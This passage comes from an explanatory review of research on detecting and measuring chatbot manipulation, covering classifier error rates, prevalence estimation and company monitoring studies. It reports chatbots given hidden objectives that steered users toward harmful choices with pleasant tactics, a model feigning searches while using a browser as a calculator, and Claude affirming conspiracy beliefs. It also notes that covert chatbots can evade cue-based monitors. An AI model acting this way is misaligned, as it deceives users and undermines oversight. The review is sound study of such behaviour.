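The order is the same, but manipulative cues were more than twice as common with simulated people as with real ones. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. The prompts may also have contributed, since the researchers note that they could make the chatbot more adversarial when no real person was at risk.

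In the control, the judge flagged fewer than 2% of ordinary helpful replies, which is reassuring even if every flag was a mistake. But the synthetic dialogues would mislead someone training a manipulation detector about how often a model manipulates real people. They also can't show which cues work, because they involve no real person whose beliefs could change.

### When the chatbot has a hidden objective

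If extra cues add little, the chatbot's objective may matter more. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 233 people who made hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an excessive product or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options, talked to one of three chatbots, and rated them again. One chatbot was neutral, one had a hidden objective to promote a harmful option, and one had the same kind of objective plus a list of psychological tactics.

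| Chatbot | Switched to a harmful option, purchases | Switched to a harmful option, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures on purchases, but the gap is large either way. Adding the list of tactics made no measurable difference, though with about 39 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 points. The chatbot without the list may also have used tactics of its own, so the result doesn't show that an objective works without any manipulative wording.

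The tactics did make the chatbot easier to detect. Among people making purchases, 28.9% of those who talked to the chatbot with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the chatbot with only the objective. A detector that looks for tactics might also work best on the chatbot that people already notice more often, even though the other was about as harmful. Most people noticed nothing, and at least three-quarters of each group found the manipulative chatbots helpful.

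The chatbot's tactics were mostly pleasant. In the emotional scenarios, it tried to make the user feel good in 45.8% of its replies and used guilt in 5.1%. A detector trained on threats and guilt trips would miss most of these tactics, and one trained to flag warmth would also flag a lot of sincere kindness.

### Can a reader of the transcript predict the effect?

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked how well a person's belief change can be predicted from the conversation. They start from a taxonomy called PUPPET, which separates whether something is manipulation from whether the manipulation is wrong. The first depends on how hidden the influence is, whether it exploits a vulnerability, and how far the speaker tailors it to the person. The second depends on whose interests the manipulation serves, how vulnerable the person is, whether the decision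 can be undone, and how much power each side has. An influence can count as manipulation without having all of the first three features.

In the experiment, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some of the chatbots had a hidden incentive, either harmful or benign, and some had a profile of the user. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For investing, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Ratings moved by about 16 points on average, counting movement in either direction. Participants whose chatbot had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

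GPT-4o then scored the conversations using prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with how much people's views changed. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137. The score from a prompt based on MentalManip, the collection of film dialogues, had a correlation of −0.022.

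The near-zero correlations show that these scores are useless as estimates of influence, but not that the prompts failed to find manipulation, as Shen and colleagues point out. The test covered all the conversations, including those with an honest chatbot, and counted movement in any direction. If honest and manipulative advice moved people equally far, even a perfect manipulation detector's scores would have zero correlation with how far people moved.

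Models did better when asked directly to predict each person's final rating from the initial rating and the conversation. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made little difference for most models.

The errors were still large. Always guessing the average change would give a root mean squared error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the changes. GPT-4o's error was 20.0 and Llama-3.1-70B's was 21.9. Some of the correlation may come from the initial rating, since a person who starts at 95 has little room to go up. Newer, stronger models may predict better, but two people can give similar replies and leave with different beliefs, which limits any prediction from text.

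Emotional wording doesn't seem to show whether someone is being manipulated. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to report their belief after every message from a GPT-5 persuader. They found no clear link between how much the messages appealed to emotion or logic and how much people's beliefs changed overall, while appeals to authority were associated with slightly less change. The sample had only 32 people, but the pattern was the same in 750 debates from an earlier experiment.

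### What should a detector look for?

Researchers and lawmakers disagree about which part of manipulation matters most: the technique, the speaker's intent, a hidden incentive or the effect on the person. The table applies each criterion to the two invented replies, assuming that the supplement's seller may be paying for the chatbot.

| Target | Carbon monoxide warning | Invented trial | What the transcript leaves out |
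|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | An obvious appeal to fear | Nothing obvious | Whether the danger and the trial are real |
| Intent | To protect the family | A lie or an honest error | What the speaker knew and wanted |
| Hidden incentive | None | Perhaps a share of the sales | Who instructed the chatbot and who profits |
| Effect | The family leaves the house | The user may buy the supplement | What the person would otherwise have done |

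Manipulative techniques are the easiest target to find in a transcript. A reader can see flattery, a false choice or an appeal to guilt, and can sometimes spot a claim that contradicts an earlier one. But a reader can't tell an invented trial from a real one without checking it.

People who focus on intent can explain why a lie is worse than a mistake. But a definition that requires deliberate manipulation, such as the one from Akbulut and colleagues, is hard to apply to a language model, which may make up a trial without being told to mislead anyone. A company can look for evidence of intent in its chatbot's instructions and in any record of its planning, but an outsider usually has neither.

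A hidden incentive is more concrete than an intention, because it can be written down in a contract or a set of instructions. It also matters to users, who would probably weigh a chatbot's advice differently if they knew it earned a commission. Two annotators agreed well on whether Shen and colleagues' chatbots had pursued their assigned incentives (0.80, where 1 is perfect), but less on how manipulative the conversations were (0.61) and which tactic a reply used (0.47). The first two figures come from only 17 conversations, and the annotators presumably knew what each incentive was. The task is much harder without that knowledge, as Jiang and colleagues found in their customer-service study.

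That study also suggests getting around the problem by comparing what a model recommends with and without the operator's instructions. This can expose a hidden incentive even if every sentence is polite and true, but it requires access to the model, not just a transcript.

The European Union's AI Act emphasises effects. It bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This limit is attractive because a law that punished every ineffective guilt trip would be unworkable. But an effect on belief doesn't identify manipulation, because good evidence changes minds too. Effects also depend on the audience. In the Google DeepMind experiments, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons of how often people changed their views or acted on them. To detect effects, a developer has to measure people's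 beliefs or behaviour, preferably against a control group.

### The case for judging the wording

Wording is still worth monitoring, because some techniques are objectionable whether or not they work. If a chatbot tells a grieving man that his late wife would be ashamed of him for cancelling his subscription, it has wronged him even if he cancels anyway. Akbulut and colleagues call this "process harm", as opposed to the "outcome harm" of a bad decision. They hold that manipulation always involves process harm because it fails to respect a person's ability to decide. On this view, such messages are worth detecting and stopping, even though the detector fails to predict belief change.

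Wording is also often the only evidence available to a monitor. A platform that receives a message usually doesn't know what the reader believed beforehand, who paid for the message or what the reader did next. Before a model is released, there are no users to observe, but developers can still count manipulative cues in thousands of test conversations.

Those counts can provide evidence about the chatbot, even if a single flag proves little about any one user. At the rates in the synthetic dialogues, the judge would flag about 2% of replies from a chatbot that was only helping, 22% from one with a covert goal, and 64% from one with orders to manipulate. The differences would be smaller with real people, and a chatbot with a covert goal could avoid the eight cues. Still, a sharp rise in the count would be a good reason to inspect the chatbot's instructions.

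Flags may also help the person in the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For about half of them, the interface showed a warning after the third reply, marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic, and offered an explanation of the tactic and the incentive behind it. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than the beliefs of people who saw no warnings.

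The effect is large, but participants had nearly ideal information. The flags came from the chatbot's own plan instead of a detector's guess, and they revealed the hidden incentive as well as the technique. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the individual flags from that of the general warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. And every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so distrust was always the right response. A fair test of a wording-based detector would include honest chatbots and the detector's real mistakes, to measure how many people would ignore an honest warning, such as one about carbon monoxide, because it was labeled manipulative.

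## Can such detectors monitor AI persuasion at scale?

These detectors could help people find conversations worth reading, and could reveal large differences between chatbots. They can't reliably show that a single conversation is manipulative. They also can't show how common manipulation is unless people label a large random sample of real conversations. Manipulation is probably rare, so even a detector that wrongly flags only a small share of harmless conversations would flag far more harmless conversations than manipulative ones.

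How much an error matters depends on the purpose of the monitoring.

| Purpose | Errors that do little harm | Errors that ruin the result |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging single conversations | Missed cases, if the aim is only to find examples | A false-alarm rate of even a few percent |
| Estimating how common manipulation is | Errors whose rates in real conversations are accurately known | A small mistake about the false-alarm rate |
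| Comparing chatbots or tracking change | Errors that stay the same across chatbots and over time | Errors that vary with writing style or topic |

### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a company monitors a million conversations, of which 1,000 are manipulative, a base rate of 0.1%. A detector that catches 80% of the manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce 800 correct flags and 49,950 false alarms. Only about 1.6% of its flags would be correct.

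For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08%, or one in every 1,250 harmless conversations. Few detectors seem to come close. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, wrongly flagged 35% of the film dialogues that readers in Wang and colleagues' study had unanimously judged harmless.

Longer conversations give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. Akbulut and colleagues' judge flagged 1.9% of replies from a chatbot that was only helping simulated people decide. If all those flags were mistakes and the mistakes were independent, a ten-reply conversation would have a 17% chance of at least one false alarm. Mistakes probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure, but a false-alarm rate per reply still can't be used as a rate per conversation.

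A second detector could check the flagged conversations. If it kept 90% of the manipulative ones and only 1% of the harmless ones, 720 correct flags and about 500 false alarms would remain, so 59% of the flags would be right. But that assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If the second one repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only 2.8% of the remaining flags would be right. Different language models tend to make the same mistakes, so the real share would probably fall between these figures.

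Whether a low success rate is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. A researcher looking for examples would read about 63 flagged conversations to find a manipulative one, instead of 1,000 chosen at random. But if a company warned users automatically, 98% of the warnings would be wrong, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

### Estimating how common manipulation is

The detector in the example flags 5.075% of all conversations, about 50 times the true share of manipulative ones. A company that knows the detector's error rates can correct for this:

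prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of manipulative conversations that the detector catches. Here the formula correctly gives (5.075% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 0.1%.

The formula's estimate can be far off if the error rates were measured on text unlike the conversations being monitored. Suppose the developer measured a false-alarm rate of 5% on synthetic conversations, but the rate on real ones is 6%. The detector flags 6.074% of the million conversations, and the formula gives a prevalence of 1.43%, more than 14 times the true value. If the real false-alarm rate were 4%, the formula would give −1.23%, which is obviously wrong because prevalence can't be negative.

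Detectors' performance changes a lot with the setting and the subtlety of the writing, so a difference of one percentage point between synthetic and real text would be unsurprising. The same mistake would matter much less if manipulation were common. At a true prevalence of 30%, the formula would give an estimate of 30.9%.

Measuring the false-alarm rate more precisely is impractical. To estimate a prevalence of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, the company would need to know the false-alarm rate to within about 0.04 points. That would take about 1.3 million real conversations already known to be harmless.

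### Correcting the estimate with human labels

A better approach is to have people label a random sample of the conversations being monitored, then use the differences between their labels and the detector's to correct its overall estimate. One such method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), its uses include estimating how common a disease is from a few confirmed diagnoses and many predictions.

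*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a general formula, which for this task becomes

estimate = λ × (share flagged) + average of (human label − λ × detector flag)

The share flagged comes from the unlabelled conversations, and the average comes from the human-labelled sample. Labels and flags are 1 for manipulative and 0 for harmless, and λ sets the detector's weight.

Suppose the detector flags 6.07% of the million conversations. Readers label a random 10,000 of them and find 10 manipulative (0.10%), while the detector flags 607 of the same 10,000 (6.07%). With λ set to 1, the estimate is 6.07% + (0.10% − 6.07%), or 0.10%. The company doesn't need to know the detector's hit rate or false-alarm rate, and the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the detector is biased.

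But in this example the human labels alone had already given the answer, with a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points. Adding the detector with λ at 1 widens the margin to about 0.47 points, because the number of false alarms in the sample varies by chance. A well-chosen λ, about 0.013 here, avoids this by giving the detector very little weight.

The detector then saves hardly any human labelling. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the predictions and the truth. In this example R² is only about 1%, because almost all the flags are false alarms. If half the conversations were manipulative, the same detector would cut the labelling by about 56%.

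If 0.1% of conversations are manipulative, estimating that rate to within 0.05 percentage points without the detector takes about 15,000 human labels. At three minutes per conversation, one reader would need 750 hours and would find about 15 manipulative conversations.

The detector is more useful for choosing which conversations people read. If readers labelled about 2,200 flagged conversations and 4,300 unflagged ones, and the analyst weighted each group by its true size, these 6,500 labels would in theory give the same precision as 15,000. Design-based supervised learning, a related correction method, suits this plan because it uses human labels sampled with known probabilities. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) extends this idea by choosing texts for human labelling based partly on how hard they are to annotate.

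However, the 4,300 unflagged conversations would contain only about one manipulative conversation on average, and each one found would represent more than 200 others. Readers would have a 40% chance of finding none, and the estimate would then leave out everything the detector missed. Using the detector's scores instead of yes-or-no flags might help, since *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping a model's full probabilities can materially affect efficiency.

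*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) tested design-based supervised learning on 18 text-labelling tasks. The estimates had little bias, and their confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The paper notes that the method isn't meant for classifying single documents or for cases where the target population differs from the labelled one. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) states that prediction-powered inference similarly requires the labelled and unlabelled texts to come from the same distribution, so labels on synthetic debates can't correct an estimate for real conversations.

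Both methods also treat the human labels as correct. If 0.1% of conversations were manipulative, and readers found all of them but misjudged one harmless conversation in 200, they would report a prevalence of 0.6%. Readers disagree about manipulation far more often than that, so human labels may be the largest source of error when manipulation is rare. A company could have several experienced readers review every conversation that one reader called manipulative, which would add little work because there would be few of them.

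### Anthropic's study of real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from Claude's maker Anthropic, is the largest published study of related harms in real conversations. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values. This isn't a measure of manipulation as such, because flattery or a user's own wish to hand over decisions can have the same effects as manipulation.

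The classifiers were general language models given written instructions, not detectors trained on synthetic data. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 conversations on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, which Opus found in 0.076% of all conversations. In one group of cases, Claude told users that ordinary events proved they were victims of a conspiracy. Moderate or severe potential problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development.

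The validation was too small to show how many of the severe ratings were mistakes. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, for 350 ratings in total. Opus's rating matched the person's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The researchers included extra severe cases, which helps test whether Opus can tell the levels apart but not how often it raises false alarms in ordinary traffic. Even zero false alarms on 50 randomly chosen harmless conversations would show only that the false-alarm rate was probably below 6%.

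The rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to 1% of the conversations it read, those mistakes could account for the whole figure. The true rate could also be higher, because in a test on 5,000 conversations with user feedback, the small model removed about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers make mistakes and that their results aren't high-precision estimates. For example, their summaries showed that the classifier for users who treat the AI as a master had also flagged users who made the AI call them "Master". They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They consider the rates they found (0.048% for distorted beliefs and 0.018% for actions) a likely lower bound. That is plausible because many people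 would never return to report their regret, but it is true only if missed cases outnumber false alarms. The researchers checked the classifiers for these signs on only a handful of examples.

Anthropic could make the main figures more reliable by having people label a few thousand of the conversations that Opus read, including many it rated harmless, and a sample of those the small model removed.

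### Comparing chatbots and tracking change

Comparisons are easier because errors that stay the same cancel out. Suppose 0.1% of one chatbot's conversations are manipulative and 0.2% of another's. The detector from the first example would flag 5.075% of the first chatbot's conversations and 5.15% of the second's. Both figures are far too high, but their order is right, and dividing the difference by 0.75 (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate) gives the true difference of 0.1 percentage points.

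A difference that small is unreliable. Even with a million conversations from each chatbot, chance could shift the measured gap by about 0.06 percentage points, almost as much as the gap itself. And if the second chatbot's warmer style raised the detector's false-alarm rate on its conversations from 5% to 5.1%, the apparent difference would more than double. Larger differences are much more reliable. A change of style could not plausibly explain a gap as wide as the one between the helpful and manipulative chatbots in Akbulut and colleagues' simulated conversations.

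OpenAI makes comparisons of this kind for other types of misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method that takes real ChatGPT conversations, stops each at a user's message, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then grades the replies. After release, it also grades real conversations with the new model, so the researchers can test the forecasts they made from the simulated replies. The study used about 1.3 million conversations in all.

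The method correctly predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 large changes in how often disallowed content, such as sexual material, appeared. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty, got 7 right. Predicted and actual rates also correlated well overall (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the graders later found 35.2.

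These results don't show that the graders are right about what counts as misbehaviour, because the same graders produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. A grader that always missed half the cases could still predict the direction of a change. Williams and colleagues describe their rates as the output of fixed measuring procedures that "may be imperfect".

They also found that rates often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. Changes to the chatbot's instructions may explain part of this. Anyone tracking manipulation would therefore need measurements from many weeks, rather than one before and one after a release.

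*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists 19 categories, but manipulation isn't one of them. The closest are emotional reliance and several forms of deception, such as lying about tools. The paper's method should also work for manipulative replies if someone had a good grader for them. It would be less suited to manipulation that builds up over a long conversation, because it generates only one new reply.

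Changes in detection rates over time are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's study, Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise also appeared within high-risk topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain it. But people may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. A change in Claude's style could also have altered the classifiers' error rates. Labelling a few hundred conversations from each month by hand would help to rule that out.

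User satisfaction is a poor substitute for such labels. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. OpenAI has models search past conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse, then check whether ChatGPT was responsible. This may find many problems but would tend to miss manipulation that users enjoy.

### Cost and access

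The three main types of detector differ in what they cost and who can use them.

| Detector | Labelled examples | Input | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained classifier | Hundreds to thousands for training | The text | Low, on an ordinary server |
| General model, zero-shot | None for training, but some for testing | The text | A full reading by a large model |
| Linear probe | About 100 per category in Jaipersaud and colleagues' study | A language model's internal activity | Almost nothing if the model is already running |

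Having a general model read a million conversations isn't especially expensive. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per conversation and $1 per million tokens, one pass costs $2,000. Rereading each conversation after each of ten turns, to catch manipulation as it happens, would cost about $11,000. Anthropic's two-stage design lowers the cost, because the expensive model read only 7% of the conversations. At $20 an hour, one person's 750 hours of labelling would cost $15,000, so human labelling is likely to be the main expense of a prevalence estimate.

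Probes require the least computation when a company is checking its own chatbot. Outsiders could run the text through an open model and probe that model instead, but the computation needed to run a second model would remove much of the probe's advantage.

Small classifiers suit organizations that can't send private text to another company. A hospital, for example, could run one on its own computers. It would need labelled conversations from its own setting to test the classifier, and it might find that an open general-purpose model works better.

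Outside researchers rarely have access to recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tested a public alternative, WildChat, which contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to publish. They had newer OpenAI models write fresh replies to about 100,000 of them. On average, the rates of misbehaviour in these replies were within about a factor of three of those in private conversations. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to detect a doubling in the rate. Errors were much larger for tasks in which a model uses tools or works on its own, which old chat records barely cover.

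### What companies and the law require

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers harmful manipulation as a severe risk. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, was still the latest on the company's website in July. It sets a threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, when this can reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The framework marks the threshold "exploratory" because research on the subject is at an early stage.

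The framework requires tests of whether a model is near the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company must add safeguards, which may include monitoring, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model outside the company. The framework doesn't require anyone to measure or publish how often models manipulate people in real conversations. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

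The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025. It covers only manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so a count of manipulative messages can't by itself show whether a company complied. The ban also doesn't require companies to measure the rate of such messages. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. Monitoring could still help regulators decide where to look for harm and help companies show that they checked for it.

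### Privacy and the random sample

Correcting a prevalence estimate requires people to read a random sample of private conversations, some about marriages, illnesses or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic avoided this in its main study by having models read the conversations and write anonymous summaries of groups of them. The human check used conversations that users had chosen to give feedback on, and these aren't typical of the rest.

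OpenAI's study used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, excluded business accounts and temporary chats, and removed identifying details. These limits are sensible, but people with something sensitive to discuss may be more likely to opt out. Suppose 30% of users opt out, and manipulation affects 0.3% of their conversations and 0.1% of everyone else's. The true rate would be 0.16%, but even a perfect analysis of the available data would give 0.1%.

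A company could ask randomly chosen users for permission to have one conversation read, pay those who agree, and publish the share who refuse. Refusals would still bias the result, but outsiders could judge how serious the bias might be.

### Ordinary political speech

Detectors are likely to raise many false alarms on political speech because it is full of fear, blame and loaded language. Jose and colleagues' propaganda detector flagged up to a quarter of the articles that models wrote without being told to produce propaganda, depending on the model. Suppose 5% of a million conversations are about politics, almost none of them are manipulative, and a detector wrongly flags 20% of them. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms on politics alone, compared with 800 correct flags on all subjects.

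Anthropic's instructions to its classifier show how hard the boundary is to draw. They assign a moderate rating to a reply that firmly confirms a false claim about the number of unarmed people shot by US police, and a mild rating to one that treats claims of fraud in the 2020 election as raising reasonable questions. A reply also gets a mild rating if it tells someone who fears that global warming will soon wipe out humanity that many others are concerned about climate change too. This is true but doesn't correct the exaggeration. Mild ratings don't count towards the study's main figures, but a company that acted on them could discourage its chatbot from discussing common political worries.

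A monitor also has to distinguish a chatbot that persuades its user from one that helps the user persuade others. A resident who wants to save the night bus might ask a chatbot to draft the speech to the town council. A detector could correctly flag the false choice in the speech's last sentence, even though the chatbot had not manipulated the resident. The company might still want to limit help with large-scale deception, but that requires a different rule from one that protects users from the chatbot.

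Da San Martino and colleagues found that readers seldom recognise propaganda that matches their own beliefs, so the people who label the examples can introduce a political bias. If most of them support one party, the detector may learn to flag that party's opponents more often. Developers can test for this by writing pairs of speeches that use the same tactics for opposite positions, such as raising and cutting immigration, and comparing how often the detector flags each side. They should also measure the false alarm rate separately for political conversations, because it could be high there even if the average across all subjects is low.
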